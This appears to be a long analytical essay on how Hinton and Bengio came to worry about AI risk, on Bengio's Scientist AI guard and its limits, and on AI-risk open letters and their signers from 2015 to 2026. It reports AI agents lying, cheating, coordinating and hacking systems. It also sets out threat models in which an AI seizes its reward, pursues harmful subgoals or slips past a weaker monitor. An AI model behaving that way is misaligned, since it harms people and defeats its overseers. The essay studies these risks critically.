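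### Hinton's estimates and proposals

When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, he would say only "It's not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In June 2024 he told METR that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10 to 20% to allow for the views of people who were less worried. That December he told BBC radio there was a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher put the risk at about 10%, Hinton called that "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

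These answers don't show that Hinton became less worried after June 2024. The higher figure was his private judgment, the 10 to 20% was a compromise with his colleagues, and in the last answer he agreed with someone else's number. Because the compromise already includes other experts' opinions, averaging it with theirs would count those opinions twice.

Hinton at first urged young researchers to compare how many people were making AI more capable with how many were trying to keep it under control, and to ask where they could do more good. He later suggested that companies spend about a third of their computing power on safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* also quotes his hope that people could keep machines "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", to which he added, "But maybe not."

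By August 2025 Hinton had turned that hope into a proposal. He told a conference in Las Vegas that people should give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He thought trying to dominate machines smarter than people would fail. This gives researchers a different target from Russell's, since a mother who cares about her child doesn't let the child decide everything. But Hinton hasn't explained how to train such a machine, and the CoinRun experiment suggests that rewarding caring behaviour could teach it some other goal that merely looks like care.

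Hinton was still campaigning in late 2026. He addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September, and in November he appeared at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. Christiano now saw a real risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described the lectures as a "three-year alarm bell". Later that month Hinton told Kennedy that companies were creating "alien beings" that could threaten humanity (*'Godfather of artificial intelligence' warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, 2026). He has also said that people might have been better off never developing AI, a harsher judgment of his life's work than he gave in 2023.

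### How Bengio says he resisted the idea

Bengio had heard the arguments well before 2023, and had joined the online debate between Russell and LeCun in 2019. In an open letter to researchers at AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he explained why the arguments hadn't persuaded him. He had played down his colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would find a fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm and believed what he needed to in order to continue it.

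After ChatGPT came out, Bengio realised that the field was much closer to highly capable systems than he had assumed, and that nobody knew how to control them. He couldn't bear to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance.

Bengio was recalling this almost four years later, in a letter meant to persuade other researchers to make a similar change, so his account may be tidier than what happened. But it fits what he wrote in June 2023 in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry" (Bengio, 2023).

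### How rogue AIs may arise

Bengio set out his reasoning in May 2023 in a blog post. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. The argument has five steps:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can.
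3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does so autonomously.
4. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals reliably include the well-being of humanity.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee that. Once people know how to build superintelligence, they could therefore build a potentially rogue AI.

The second step is Hinton's comparison, and the fourth is close to Russell's argument about objectives. As Bengio acknowledged, the conclusion is only that people could build a rogue AI. The rest of the post is about why they might build one.

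The simplest route to an AI catastrophe is deliberate misuse. A single genocidal person with the know-how and enough computing power could tell a system to destroy humanity, which would require no failure of alignment. A system could also harm people while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. Asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions didn't make clear what counts as harm. A system might also learn to seize control of its own reward and then protect the supply by any means, much as an addict comes to value a drug above everything else. Finally, competition between companies and between armies favours more autonomous systems, even if nobody wants a dangerous one.

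The first route is the hardest to dismiss, but the argument for it is incomplete. By the time one person can build a superintelligent weapon, governments and companies may have many powerful AI systems to defend people with. Bengio's argument therefore works only if attack is easier than defence or the attacker is well ahead. That is plausible for an engineered virus, which needs to succeed only once, but he didn't show that it is true in general.

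Bengio thought banning autonomy and agency in systems more capable than GPT-4 would be a good first step. He also wanted governments to reduce poverty, injustice and mental illness so that fewer people would want to destroy the world. He rejected constant surveillance of every citizen because he expected it to produce a government interested mainly in keeping power. Nobody adopted the ban, and companies now sell agents far more capable than GPT-4.

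In July 2024 Bengio answered his critics in another post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Some critics thought superhuman AI was decades away, but he replied that nobody could be sure and that laws and treaties also take years. Others feared losing a race to China, but he replied that a rogue AI would threaten both countries, so each had reason to invest in safety as well as capability. Still others called the worry a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Bengio replied that the chance isn't tiny and that the loss need not be infinite.

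That last answer is right if the chance isn't tiny, but his evidence that it isn't was partly that many AI researchers say so. As one of the most cited researchers in the field, he has probably influenced what they say.

By 2026, Bengio was trying to explain misbehaviour that had already happened, including by the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traced it to two stages of training. In the first, models learn to imitate human text and can pick up human goals from it, such as staying alive. In the second, they are rewarded for pleasing human raters, which can teach them to flatter or deceive. A model trained this way behaves as if it were pursuing rewards even after training ends, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to get them.

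Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses. They came after the incidents, so the fact that they fit the incidents is only weak evidence for them. But he also predicts that such behaviour will become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. Researchers can check that prediction against the next few generations of models.

### What the changes of mind are evidence for

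Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is good evidence that they are sincere, because neither had an obvious reason to want his own field to be dangerous, and Bengio says he badly wanted it to be safe. It also shows that even people who understand neural networks extremely well can be surprised by how fast the networks improve, so an expert's assurance that some ability is decades away deserves less trust than it did in 2020.

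Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is better evidence that AI is improving quickly than that the danger is large. In 2023 they mainly changed their view of how soon highly capable AI would arrive. The argument that capable machines would be hard to control already existed, and ChatGPT hardly tested it because it mostly answered questions. Someone who already expected AI to improve quickly therefore has little reason to worry more just because Hinton and Bengio do.

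Hinton and Bengio did not reach their conclusions independently. They had worked together for years, they were reacting to the same few products, and Bengio thanked Hinton and Krueger for comments on his post about rogue AIs. LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and saw the same products, did not change his mind. This received less press coverage, but it is also evidence about what people with their expertise conclude.

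Their expertise also covers some steps of the argument better than others. Hinton is an authority on whether copies of a network can pool what they learn, but he has no comparable record on how governments will respond or on forecasting in general. In 2016 he said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Following that advice would have been a serious mistake.

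Motivated reasoning may explain why Bengio ignored the warnings, but it doesn't show that they were right, because he could have ignored mistaken warnings for bad reasons too. A sceptic could equally suggest that people who warn of extinction enjoy the importance this gives their work. To find out who is right, people have to examine the arguments, including the one for Bengio's proposed solution.

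### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI system can cause a loss of control only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence needed to understand the world but have no goals and act only by reporting probabilities.

It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, giving more weight to those that are short and fit well. An inference machine, which is a neural network, would then answer questions by estimating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

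Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's computers, and Scientist AI must check it first. Scientist AI gives a 70% weight to the theory that the patch is routine, with a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and a 30% weight to the theory that it will disable a backup system, with a 20% chance of serious harm. The estimated risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 6.1%. If the hospital's limit is 1%, Scientist AI blocks the patch. A system that used only the likelier theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the patch.

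Bengio and colleagues would apply the same method to ambiguous rules. If an action breaks a safety rule under one plausible reading but not under another, Scientist AI would take both readings into account, whereas an agent trying to finish its task might choose the one that allows the action.

Scientist AI would also learn from text differently. A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things and may repeat them. Scientist AI would record only that someone wrote the sentence, then estimate the probability of each possible explanation, such as that the sentence is true, that the writer was mistaken, or that the writer had something to sell. The aim is to let people ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

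### Could it acquire goals anyway?

A system trained to predict well might acquire the goal of making the world more predictable. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out by never letting the effects of the system's answers influence its training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody chooses between versions according to what happened after people used them. If an answer causes a stock market crash, the crash might become a fact for a later version to explain, but it can't reward or punish the current one.

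They also argue that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to arise by accident. To help an agent carry out a complicated attack, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. For example, if an attack has to pass 20 checks and each check has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance that all 20 miss it is 1 in 10²⁰.

Their theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

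probability ≤ C × R

All the possible predictors before training are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The result depends on those two numbers, which nobody has measured for a real system. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are. The reasoning in the example with 20 checks could also fail, because the checks may not be independent. If the data contain nothing about a new kind of attack, all 20 could miss it for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data. They also accept that the network might have beliefs it can't put into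 words, so nobody could inspect them.

Another difficulty remains even if the system has no goals. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that once someone acts on a prediction, it becomes one of the causes of what happens. Suppose customers trust Scientist AI's forecasts about their bank. If it gives a 5% chance of collapse, they leave their money in the bank, which probably survives. If it gives 95%, they rush to withdraw and the bank probably fails. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

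Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to separate software with explicit rules that people can audit. This is sensible, but someone would have to write down which outcomes are better, and Russell's argument began with how hard that is. Another option is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That avoids the problem, but the answer is less useful to people who are about to see the forecast.

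### Turning it into an agent, or losing the race

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could turn it into an agent. They could ask what a skilled person would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and a short program could automate this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests. That would stop a careless user, but someone who had the weights and wanted a weapon would leave out the second copy. Scientist AI is therefore mainly a defence against accidents. It does little to stop the genocidal person in Bengio's 2023 post, except perhaps by helping the defenders, and he and his colleagues say that laws and treaties will also be necessary.

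A company might also prefer agents because they do more of the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI might reach superhuman performance without being an agent, but expects economic pressure to favour fully autonomous systems. Bengio himself said in 2023 that competition would favour them.

Bengio's best answer is that companies could keep their agents and use Scientist AI to check them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent, however its developers built it. But Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would then have to keep up with the richest AI companies while using a less proven method.

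Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models as guards in the short term. This is much cheaper, but those models learned by imitating people, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid. A guard built from the same kind of model as the agent might also share its blind spots.

### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio says he plans to raise billions more.

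The full system doesn't exist yet. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims, but doesn't supply a finished method. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the group's preferred mathematical techniques only on narrow problems with short theories, and had yet to show that the techniques would work at the scale of a leading AI model.

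At the start of 2026, Bengio published the latest edition of the international safety report he chairs. Asked at the time whether researchers would solve alignment in time, he told Transformer, "I really don't know" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and soon afterwards he briefed the UN Security Council on the recent incidents. In his October letter, however, he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

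These statements are compatible if Bengio means that the companies are on the wrong path and LawZero has found a better one. He urged researchers who put safety first to leave the companies, which he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. The letter was also a recruitment appeal, since he wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and "people like you". The need to recruit gives him a reason to sound confident about LawZero's work, and outsiders can't yet test a working Scientist AI to see whether he is right.

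## The open letters and who signed them, 2015 to 2026

Bengio wrote his October 2026 letter alone, but most of the well-known open letters on AI risk have a short text and as many signatures as the organisers can collect. Over ten years, the demands in the four most relevant letters moved from more research to a legal ban.

| Published | What the signers asked for | Who would have to act | Signatures |
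|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on making AI reliable and beneficial | AI researchers | Over 150 at first |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused | Over 30,000 eventually |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody named | Over 350 at release |
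| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Governments, by implication | Over 700 at release, over 50,000 by November |

### 2015: a request for research

The Future of Life Institute circulated the first letter at a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and published it on 12 January. It had four paragraphs and came with a twelve-page list of research topics by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. The signers wanted more work on how to make AI systems "do what we want them to do".

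The research list split this into four problems, which a self-driving car can illustrate. Verification means checking that the braking software meets its specification. Validity means checking that the specification itself is right, for instance that it covers a child running into the road. Security means keeping hackers out. Control means being able to fix the car if the first three checks turn out to have missed something. The control section also covered loss of control, and quoted Eric Horvitz's concern that superintelligent systems might not act as people wish.

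Russell, Selman, Hinton and Bengio signed the letter, as did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued against Russell. Tegmark had wanted a text that both sides could accept. Etzioni felt that one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name, and he saw a letter about benefits and careful research as a way to answer it. Selman said the aim was to get researchers to pay more attention to safety and to inform the public without alarming it.

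Few people objected to the 2015 letter, because signing it required no sacrifice and it prohibited nothing. For the same reasons, a professor's signature on it is almost no evidence that the professor feared a catastrophe.

### March 2023: a six-month pause

The institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted AI laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, which inspectors could have measured, as a rough measure of a model's power.

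Bengio, Russell, Selman and Wellman signed, as did Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Anyone could sign online, and the early list included some false signatures, including one in LeCun's name. The total eventually passed 30,000, but most signatories were not AI faculty.

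Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and others thought it sensationalised a science-fiction future and distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little, since solving alignment might take decades. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

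Gates's point was the hardest to answer. A company that stopped alone would fall behind the others, and the letter's only way to make them all stop together was government action, which would probably have taken longer than six months to arrange. No company paused, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

For a course at MIT, the students Struckman and Kupiec interviewed some early signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause, and described the results in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Wired reported in August 2023 that they had approached the first hundred signers. Relatively few interviewees saw AI as a looming threat to humanity itself, and many doubted that the pause would happen or achieve much. A common worry was how fast Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others were competing.

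The interviewees read and approved the accounts of their views, so the paper is good evidence of what they thought. It is weaker evidence about the other signers, because the early signers were mostly prominent experts whom the organisers had approached, and those who agreed to talk may have differed from those who didn't. Still, it shows that some signers mainly wanted companies to slow down and other people to notice, although newspapers presented the letter as a warning of doom.

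### May 2023: one sentence on extinction

David Krueger proposed making the next statement a single sentence because a longer letter gives each reader more to disagree with. The *Statement on AI Risk* makes a much stronger claim about the danger than the earlier letters did, but it demands less, with no call for a pause, a law or a research programme.

The Center for AI Safety also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A belief becomes common knowledge only when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it. Twenty professors may all worry privately and keep quiet because each assumes that the others would laugh. A public list of signatories can quickly correct that misunderstanding.

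Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement at its release. Hinton and Bengio headed the list and LeCun was not on it, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, also signed.

The signatures of Altman and other chief executives drew the most suspicion. Critics asked why people who feared extinction kept building the technology, and suspected them of advertising its power or wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Gebru objected to hearing about the dangers from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, called the list a "wall of shame", according to AIwire (2023).

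It is reasonable to suspect the executives' motives, and I don't think the list of signatories alone can dispel that suspicion. There is much less reason to suspect a professor with no company post, who gains little from rules that favour OpenAI.

### Counting the signers at MIT, Berkeley and Cambridge

Readers can use the published list to check how widely AI professors at a given university endorsed the sentence. The count below uses the October 2024 version of the list and includes everyone the Center for AI Safety put under "AI Scientists" who gave a professorship at one of the three universities.

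| University | Names | Count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Pattie Maes, Phillip Isola, Max Tegmark, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 4 | 3 |
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt | 4 | 4 |
| Cambridge | David Krueger, Samuel Albanie, Anil Madhavapeddy | 3 | 2 |

The stricter count leaves out Tegmark, who holds a physics chair, and Madhavapeddy, whose chair is in planetary computing. Both counts leave out research staff, such as Lex Fridman at MIT and Andrew Critch at Berkeley, and professors in other fields, such as the astronomer Martin Rees at Cambridge.

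These numbers are small compared with the size of the departments. The electrical engineering and computer science departments at MIT and Berkeley each have more than 100 professors, as does Cambridge's engineering department. Berkeley's four signers are therefore less than 4% of their department. Only two of MIT's four signers, Isola and Hadfield-Menell, belong to MIT's department, and they make up less than 2% of it.

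Berkeley's AI research laboratory is a better comparison than a whole department, where many members design circuits or study databases. The laboratory has reported having more than 50 faculty members, so the four signers are at most 8% of the professors there who work on AI.

The number of signatures can't show that more than 90% of Berkeley's AI professors disagreed with the statement. Suppose that 25 of 50 professors agree, the organisers reach eight of them, and four sign. Now suppose that only five of the 50 agree, the organisers reach all five, and four sign. Both lists have four names, although support is five times higher in the first case.

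To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask every professor the same question and record refusals as well as acceptances. Nobody did, and the statement gave professors no way to answer "no".

The rest of the list suggests that signing depended heavily on being asked by a colleague. Toronto, where Hinton taught, has ten professors under "AI Scientists", while Stanford, with one of the largest AI faculties in the world, has two. Names from the same university or discipline often appear next to each other, with runs of Toronto computer scientists, physicists and philosophers, as one would expect if signers recruited their colleagues. Toronto's professors may also have been more worried.

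People also stay off lists for reasons unrelated to the claim. Some never sign joint letters, and some dislike the wording or the other signatories. Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023 because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. Anyone who had counted him as a sceptic that month would have had to correct that in May. LeCun does dissent, but the evidence is what he has said and written, not his absence from the list.

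### October 2025: a prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute's campaigns became more political from October 2023, when it joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in asking for three US policies on AI. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter that grouped AI with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The institute counted 2,672 signatures on that letter.

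The *Statement on Superintelligence* attracted far more signers, even though its demand was much stronger. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 on 22 October 2025, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. By that evening the Future of Life Institute advertised more than 15,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 the following month.

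The later totals conflict. The institute's website showed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, but the figure for July was 71,390. Petitions rarely lose nearly half their signatures in a month, so the two figures probably count different things. Neither figure is very informative about AI professors, who are a tiny share of either total.

Under the Future of Life Institute's 2025 wording, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The 2023 pause would have let companies resume after six months regardless of what they had learned, whereas the ban has no end date and puts the burden of proof on the companies.

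Nobody has said who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how large a minority could block one. Scientists would also have to agree that a kind of system was safe before anyone was allowed to build it. They might reach agreement through mathematical proofs of the sort Russell and Bengio hope for, or through evidence from weaker systems, but if neither is good enough, the prohibition would be permanent.

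The 2025 prohibition would also be harder to enforce than the 2023 pause. Inspectors can measure the computation in a training run before it starts, but they can't tell at that point whether the finished model will outperform everyone at nearly everything. The 2023 threshold was easy to check but had little to do with any particular danger. The 2025 text is about the danger its signers fear, but regulators would have to find a way to recognise it in time. A workable law would probably need a measurable threshold again, set well below superintelligence, and many signers might disagree about where to set it.

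In March 2026 the institute published another text, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which is mostly about jobs, dignity, liberty and the concentration of power. The campaign needs support from both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, so it has good reason to talk about more than extinction.

### Evitable and an open-ended halt

Krueger has gone further than any of these letters. The 2025 statement would still let companies build anything short of superintelligence. His non-profit, Evitable, wants an indefinite moratorium that would stop them now and sets no conditions for starting again.

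Krueger's position follows more easily from his other beliefs than from the letters. In August 2026 he predicted that doomsday may be less than a decade away. If he is right, and nobody can tell which training run will be the dangerous one, then it is reckless to wait until systems come close to superintelligence. Someone who thinks the danger is 30 years away, or who trusts tests to catch it, doesn't have that reason to give up the medical and scientific advances that weaker systems might provide in the meantime.

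His demand also shows how little we can infer about the professors' policy views from their shared signatures. Russell signed the 2025 statement but denied that it was a moratorium in the usual sense, while Krueger thinks nothing less than a moratorium would be enough. Both had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, which did not require them to take a position on a moratorium.

The letters' shift from calling for research to calling for prohibition therefore only partly reflects changes in the professors' views. Some did change their minds. Bengio signed in 2015, when he thought any catastrophe was remote, and again in 2025, when he thought one might be close. Others, including LeCun and Etzioni, stopped signing as the demands grew stronger, so the later lists would look more radical even if nobody had changed their mind.

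### Company staff speak up, July to September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed their own open letter. Only about a hundred AI professors were among the first signers of the 2023 statement, but the companies are much larger than university departments and the two texts were different.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew the most attention. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry.

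*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon's argument in more detail. Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move fast, but he did not accuse either of faking it. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He argued that private companies should not be making this decision on their own.

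In another post he denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives and senior researchers often choose milder words for the press than they use in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views for that post within two days, and describes how other people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then came forward. In *‘Really scary’*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) wrote that the warning had grabbed people's attention in a way earlier ones hadn't.

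Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. According to Stanciuc, he gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and wrote that the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. His statement was probably more important than Coxon's, because he still had his job and was describing the state of his own work, while Coxon was a young researcher who had worked on a different problem and had just quit.

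The professors responded within about a day. Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. He told BBC Newsnight that nobody knew how to make a good estimate and that it would be silly to put it at only 1%. *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 or fewer. He expected governments to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to replace people, but was unsure whether they would do so in time.

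According to 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Bengio pointed out that company scientists often notice risks months before the public can use a model, so society needs to hear from them. Two days later, he added that the companies' attempts to fix misbehaviour might be hiding it by rewarding systems that cheat without being caught.

Paul Christiano, who is not a professor but whose work many of these professors use, warned that "most people could die". He announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit to reduce the risk, according to Semafor. His announcement came within three days of another researcher leaving the industry because of the danger.

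Press reports sometimes misattributed Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. 凤凰网 attributed it to Coxon, and 董's summary attributed it to Hinton, who had called 10% reasonable when asked about the figure. A casual reader could easily have concluded that three experts had each worked out the same probability, when only Hubinger had made an estimate.

### The Royal Society letter

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science. All were fellows or foreign members of the society. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* opens with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". They state that none of them has significant involvement with AI companies.

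They wanted the Royal Society to declare an emergency. They also asked it to use its authority to convince the government and the media, according to Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026). Other researchers could sign too, and almost 200 people had done so by the next day (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, 2026).

The Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians had spoken up because they can see the speed of AI progress for themselves, perhaps more clearly than other scientists. They know which problems are hard, and they can check a proof without trusting the company whose model produced it. Green was replying to the common claim that warnings about AI are hype from companies that want to protect their interests.

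That is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it covers only half of what the letter is about. Mathematicians are excellent judges of how quickly AI is getting better at mathematics, but they have no special authority on whether a system that proves theorems will also resist correction. Their letter supports the claim that capabilities are growing fast. It does not help settle the dispute about control that Russell and Bengio have with their critics.

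The fellows are still not AI faculty, so counting them as AI professors would be a mistake. Their letter is also separate from a declaration that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued the same month. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, describes that declaration as a protest about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. Here, misalignment means a conflict of interests between two groups of people, not machines pursuing the wrong goals.

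Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, published Green's post on his blog and supported the letter. He is a fellow of the society but could not sign because he had worked with AI companies, so a count of signatures would miss his support.

By November the society's response was to hold a conference. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that this was the response the signers wanted.

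### Have company staff overtaken the professors?

The 2023 extinction list includes about 160 professors under "AI Scientists" and about 100 signers who gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer. Hubinger and Christiano were already on it. The public mostly noticed the chief executives and famous professors, so the many ordinary company researchers who signed were easy to miss.

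By September 2026 company staff were clearly getting more attention than the professors. Hinton and Bengio had been giving similar warnings for more than three years, but the subject returned to the front pages only when a little-known 27-year-old resigned. Bengio acknowledged that company staff also have better information. Professors can test models after their release and study small ones in a laboratory, but they usually can't observe the newest systems during training.

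The professors still matter as a check on employees' claims. When Coxon's posts spread, journalists asked Hinton whether they were exaggerated. This check works only if the professor knows something the employee doesn't, or at least judges the same facts without the same interests. Hinton had no separate calculation of the chance of extinction, so his agreement should persuade readers less than the headlines implied.

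Both groups have interests of their own. Employees may own shares in the companies they criticise, and those who stay have managers to consider. Coxon's decision to leave the industry makes promoting Anthropic an unlikely motive. Bengio is raising money for LawZero, and several other professors on the 2023 list held company posts. The fellows of the Royal Society tried to solve this by excluding anyone with significant company ties, but that lost them Tao's signature and meant that nobody on their list could report from inside a company on how the newest models behave.

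## Joint papers, scientific reports and legislation, 2023 to 2026

Signers of an open letter can share a fear but disagree about what to do. From October 2023, several professors who had signed the extinction statement also made specific proposals in two papers in the journal *Science*, at meetings with Chinese colleagues and in letters about particular bills.

### A plan for companies and governments

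Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) proposed the broadest plan in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024.

| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell |
| Toronto | Geoffrey Hinton, Gillian Hadfield, Sheila McIlraith, Tegan Maharaj |
| Oxford | Philip Torr, Atılım Güneş Baydin, Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann |
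| Tsinghua | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan |
| Hebrew University | Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Yuval Noah Harari |
| One author each | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), David Krueger (Cambridge), Jeff Clune (British Columbia), Frank Hutter (Freiburg), Gao Qiqi (East China University of Political Science and Law), Daniel Kahneman (Princeton), Ashwin Acharya (RAND) |

Some of them are not AI faculty. Harari is a historian, Kahneman was a psychologist, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Nobody on the list gave MIT or Stanford as an employer. Abbeel and Darrell are not among the four Berkeley professors who signed the 2023 extinction statement, which confirms that not signing it doesn't imply disagreement.

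The authors estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because the estimate is a share of papers rather than of spending, it doesn't show how much spending would have to rise.

| Who would act | What the authors asked for |
|---|---|
| Companies | Commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model shows a specific dangerous ability |
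| Companies | Show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits |
| Governments | Set up well-funded expert regulators that can act quickly |
| Governments | Register the most advanced systems, monitor supercomputers, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers |
| Governments | Make companies give outside auditors full access to models from the start of development |
| Governments | Hold developers and owners liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented |
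| Governments | Be ready to license or halt development, limit AI systems' autonomy and demand security that can withstand state hackers |

A company would show that its plans are safe by writing a safety case, as aircraft makers do. If it wanted an AI agent to help run a power grid, for example, it would list the ways the agent could cause a blackout, describe the safeguard against each, and give evidence that outsiders could check. The regulator would set the acceptable level of risk and could hold the company liable if its claims proved false.

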